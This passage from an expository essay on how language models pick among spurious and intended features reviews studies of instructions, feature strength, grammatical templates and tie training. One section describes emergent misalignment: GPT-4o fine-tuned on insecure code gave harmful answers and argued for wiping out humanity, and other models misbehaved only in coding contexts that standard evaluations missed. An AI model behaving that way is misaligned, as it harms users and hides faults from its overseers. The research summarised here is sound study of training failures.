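On average, a plain instruction had no effect on the original model. For the instruction-trained model, it worked slightly better than replacing eight of the 16 examples with ones that only the alternative rule fits. But the effect varied widely between rules. On MultiNLI, an instruction raised the instruction-trained model's use of the government-or-fiction rule from 29 to 71 percent, while its use of word overlap fell from 39 to 35 percent.

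The contradicting examples sometimes had almost no effect. One alternative rule on MultiNLI was whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not". With eight examples that fitted only this rule, the instruction-trained model followed it 35.4 percent of the time, up from 34.7 percent. For a Bayesian learner that expects one label in ten to be wrong, each contradicting example shifts the odds towards this rule by a factor of nine, and eight shift them by a factor of 43 million. Such a learner would still favour the usual rule only if it had started out almost certain of it. A more likely explanation, which Si and colleagues consider, is that the model partly recognises a familiar task from the look of the prompt instead of working out the rule from the labels.

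In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave the same kind of problem to people as well as models. Each sentence had two features that could decide its label, X or Y. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. People and models first saw an instruction, which either named the deciding feature or left it out, and one example of each label. The examples alone could not show which feature mattered. When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks, and the best instruction-trained models came close. Most other models did poorly, including the largest ones that had not been trained on human feedback.

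When the instruction didn't name the feature, people mostly guessed, as they should have. But when the intended feature was negation (whether the sentence said "may" or "may not"), they were right every time. Nothing in the examples pointed to negation, so they were using an inductive bias of their own. A person who always picks negation will be wrong whenever the other feature is intended.

In a second test, people and models saw up to twenty examples, one at a time, and were told the right answer after each. If the two features vary independently, the wrong feature still fits the first k examples with probability 2^−(k−1), which is about 6 percent after five examples and 0.2 percent after ten. The best model did better than the people, who may have been tired or distracted by the end. Neither did as well as an ideal learner, which answers perfectly as soon as the examples rule out the wrong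 feature.

Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It matched the instruction-trained model, although it had never trained on the features in the test. The same amount of training on examples in which only one feature varied did not improve its performance. The model had apparently learned to look for examples that distinguish between two rules, which is a more useful bias than a fixed preference for one feature.

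### A strength for every feature

The informal experiment that trained a language model to tell Spanish code from English prose was one of 1,326 in a larger project. The researchers paired 37 yes/no features of text, such as language, formality, capital letters and whether the passage contains a lie. For each pair, they trained a classifier on texts where the two features always went together, then tested it on texts where they did not. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

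For each pair of features A and B, the researchers measured D, the classifier's average log-odds in favour of following A on the test texts. They found that they could give each feature a single number, its strength s, so that

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. When the researchers left out one pair of features and calculated the strengths from the rest, those strengths correctly predicted, in 92.4 percent of cases, which of the two features would win.

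Language and the spelling of words with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. In one case, the researchers trained a classifier to separate emotional passages full of lies from flat, truthful ones. When they tested it on a flat passage in which every sentence was absurdly false, it grouped the passage with the truthful ones at odds of about 270 to 1.

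Stating the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning usually moved the classifier towards that feature. It hardly helped with probing, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a weighted sum of its internal activations. The instruction changed the model's answer far more than it changed how the model represented the passage. With Qwen3.6-27B, which is about sixteen times larger, fine-tuning gave more weight to harmfulness even without an instruction, and naming the feature worked for lying too.

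Texts in which the features predicted different labels also helped. Their effect depended on their number, not their share of the training set, as in the earlier calculation with cows on sand. When the researchers added a group of texts in which only the intended feature matched the label, the classifier usually got the remaining group right, unless the other feature was much stronger. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned.

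These results suggest that a pretrained model relies on some features over others in a fairly stable order, which has little to do with how much people care about those features. The project relied heavily on AI tools to run experiments, and its main author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, though the overall picture is probably right. The prompt in the main experiments also did not say what its two categories, X and Y, were for, so following the stronger feature was not a mistake.

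### Sentence pattern against meaning

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines a spurious pattern that is harder to notice than a date stamp. Questions about a subject often share a grammatical form, so a model can learn to associate the form with the subject. A model should answer "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?" If it gives the same answer to "Where is Paris undefined?", it may be responding to the sequence of word types and the name "Paris" rather than to the sentence's meaning.

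The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an openly published language model, on 21,606 statements about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own grammatical template. They then reworded the statements and also swapped templates between subjects. The table shows accuracy for the versions trained to follow instructions, labelled by their number of weights in billions.

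| Test statements | 1B | 7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual template, original words | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Usual template, key words replaced by opposites | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Usual template, random words | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Different template, same meaning | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Template from another subject, original words | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All three models did better when a change reversed the meaning but kept the grammar than when it kept the meaning but changed the grammar. The gap shrank from 37 points in the smallest model to 9 in the largest. In one of the paper's examples, a model still answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but accuracy on such sentences was low (third row), so grammar alone was usually not enough to produce the expected answer.

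The drop in the last row is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The researchers wrote every template as a neutral statement that one thing is related to another, to avoid giving away the subject. But Paris is related to fashion and the Seine as well as to France, so the template was the main clue to which kind of answer they wanted. A model that learned to use this clue was following its training data. This part of the experiment shows that models pick up such associations easily, but not that they prefer grammar when the meaning is also enough to determine the answer.

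Shaib and colleagues then tested ordinary models on prompts from a public training collection. The task was to judge whether a message is positive or negative, with synonyms replacing some words. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But a template counted as familiar for an item if the model had answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model will tend to do better on reworded versions of prompts it got right, whatever it relies on, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The researchers also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on this collection, and they tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

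### Spurious patterns in preference training

Developers also train language models on preferences. A person or another model compares two answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely. Longer or more flattering answers may win more often, so the model can learn to make its answers longer or more flattering instead of better.

A simplified model of this training gives each answer a value, a weighted sum of its features, and defines the margin m as the value of the preferred answer minus that of the other. The penalty for one comparison is

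ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Researchers who analysed this model in 2026 proved that, under certain assumptions, training puts some weight on spurious features even if every comparison is correct and the number of comparisons is unlimited. They proposed a remedy called tie training, which adds pairs of answers that are equally good and labels each pair both ways or at random. For a pair labelled both ways, the penalty is

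ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ln(1 + e^m),

which is lowest when m is zero. Two equally good answers do not differ in the features that make an answer good, so the only way to bring m to zero is to reduce the weight on whatever else separates them. Developers do not have to know what that is, as long as some of the tied pairs differ in it.

An experiment tested this by having Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In the training data, spurious details such as street number and lobby size correlated at 0.99 with the hotel's real value.

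| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in spurious details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The model's pretraining text presumably covered hotels well enough to give it no basis for linking street numbers to quality, but it still relied at least partly on the spurious details. In a related test with a simpler network, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25 percent as the number of ordinary comparisons increased from 2,000 to 128,000. It rose to about 70 percent when a quarter of the data were ties.

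Tie training needs judges who can recognise when two answers are equally good. If judges overrate confident answers, they will call a confident, worse answer a tie with a hesitant, better one, and training on that pair will not remove the error. The method protects against patterns in correctly judged comparisons, but it does not correct mistakes the judges make consistently.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

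Fine-tuning can also teach a model more than its examples contain. In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and argued for wiping out humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). It had learned something closer to the general rule "behave badly" than to the narrow rule "write unsafe code".

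A small calculation shows why a model might learn the general rule. Let its tendency to misbehave be 3a + b·c, where c is 1 in coding tasks and 0 elsewhere. The weight a controls a general disposition to behave badly, and b affects coding only. The factor 3 represents an assumption that pretraining has made the general disposition easy to strengthen. The training examples are all coding tasks, so fitting them requires 3a + b = 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. The tendency to misbehave outside coding is then 0.9, almost as high as the 1 in coding tasks.

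Measurements on real models support the idea that the general solution is easier. Soligo and colleagues found it more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on Turner and colleagues' dataset of risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other topics at the same or lower training error. This is weak evidence that a narrower solution is hard to reach, because they varied only the schedule, for one model and one dataset.

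They also found that the model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how safe its answers were afterwards. What the model had learned earlier therefore helps determine where the bad behaviour appears.

Harmless-looking data can have a similar effect. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with measured, factually defensible, right-leaning answers. The model's answers also moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday plans. Fine-tuning on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved the model to the left. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers to open questions about social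 groups 28 percent of the time, and the original model never did.

Graham and colleagues then put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, without changing its weights. Its answers on other topics shifted in the same direction, but less, so the model must already have associated views on economics with views on crime and culture. People who hold one set of views often hold the other, so it is reasonable to infer an author's politics from 200 answers. But the developers wanted only answers about economics, so from their point of view the mistake was to adopt the author's politics.

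Adding examples of good behaviour on other topics should favour the narrow rule. In the calculation above, such examples require 3a = 0, which leaves b = 1, so the model misbehaves only in coding tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports something close to this. When researchers mixed insecure code with harmless conversations, DeepSeek-V3.1 looked well behaved on the standard questions. When the prompt set up a coding context, the model misbehaved more often if its training data had contained more insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern. The standard questions could not reveal the problem because they resembled the harmless part of the training data, just as a held-out photograph from the same farm cannot reveal reliance on the date stamp.

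Researchers dispute how robust these effects are. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families it tested, including the very large Qwen3.5-397B. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. This misled the researchers until they checked and found that most of the apparent correction came from an artefact in the data, a difference in response length. After they evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

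The cause is also unsettled. Domingues and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a bad character already in the model, the model infers an intention from the examples, or the training process produces the effect. The evidence for each comes from different models and datasets, so nobody can yet test them against each other. The first two overlap a good deal with the idea that pretraining makes some interpretations of the examples easier to adopt.

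### What would count as understanding?

Some people hold that large pretrained models only fit patterns, and that pretraining gives them more patterns to fit. Chapman takes a version of this view when he describes image classifiers as checking vast numbers of shallow patterns. The philosopher John Searle defended a stronger version in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and argued that this person could give perfect answers without understanding a word. On Searle's view, no test of a program's answers could show that it understands.

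Others hold that knowing what a cow is is just having the right preferences, well supported by experience. Someone who knows what a cow is recognises one on a beach, expects it to keep its shape when it walks onto sand, and ignores a date stamp because cameras print them. If a pretrained model does all this because of what it has learned about cows and cameras, then on this view it understands cows in the sense that matters for choosing a pattern. The last step of the argument must then be tested for each model.

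Taking shortcuts does not show that a model lacks understanding, because people and animals take them too. Geirhos and colleagues made this comparison with the rats that smelled the paint in a maze. Tamkin and colleagues' participants settled on negation without evidence for it, but nobody would conclude that they did not understand the sentences. A correct choice does not prove understanding either. A model that always ranks shape above background will label a cow on a beach correctly, even if the ranking has nothing to do with what the task is for.

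These views, except Searle's, lead to different predictions. A model that has only a fixed order of preference among features should choose the same feature whatever the task is for, while a model that uses its knowledge should change its choice when the purpose changes. One could repeat the test with Spanish code and English prose, and tell the model that a computer will try to run everything in category X. This does not name the feature, but anyone who knows what code is can work out that language is irrelevant. The experiments that named the intended feature are a weaker test, because the model did not have to work out which feature mattered.

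Another test is to change the cause of a spurious pattern. The team could tell a model that from tomorrow all the cameras, including the tour company's, will print the date. A system that connects stamps with cameras should stop relying on the stamp at once, without new labelled photographs, while one that has only learned that stamps go with cows would need them.

Researchers could also test whether a model's choices are consistent with its answers to direct questions. Suppose the hotel model answers that street numbers do not make a hotel better, but they still affect its recommendations. It would then have the relevant knowledge without using it to make recommendations. To look for the same gap inside a model, researchers could block the features it uses to answer the question and check whether its recommendations change.

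The results so far are mixed and come mostly from small or old models. The instruction-trained GPT-3 could switch to the government-or-fiction rule when told to, but not to the word-overlap rule, though any literate person could have followed it. Qwen3.6-27B could learn to detect lies when the prompt named lying, but the 1.7-billion-weight model had more trouble. Larger models may well do better on tests of purpose and cause.

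Even a model that passed all these tests could not always tell what its designers wanted. If the team had sorted its photographs into piles marked X and Y by the camera that took them, a zoologist would probably guess that the piles were for cows and camels, and she would find nothing in the photographs to show that she was wrong.
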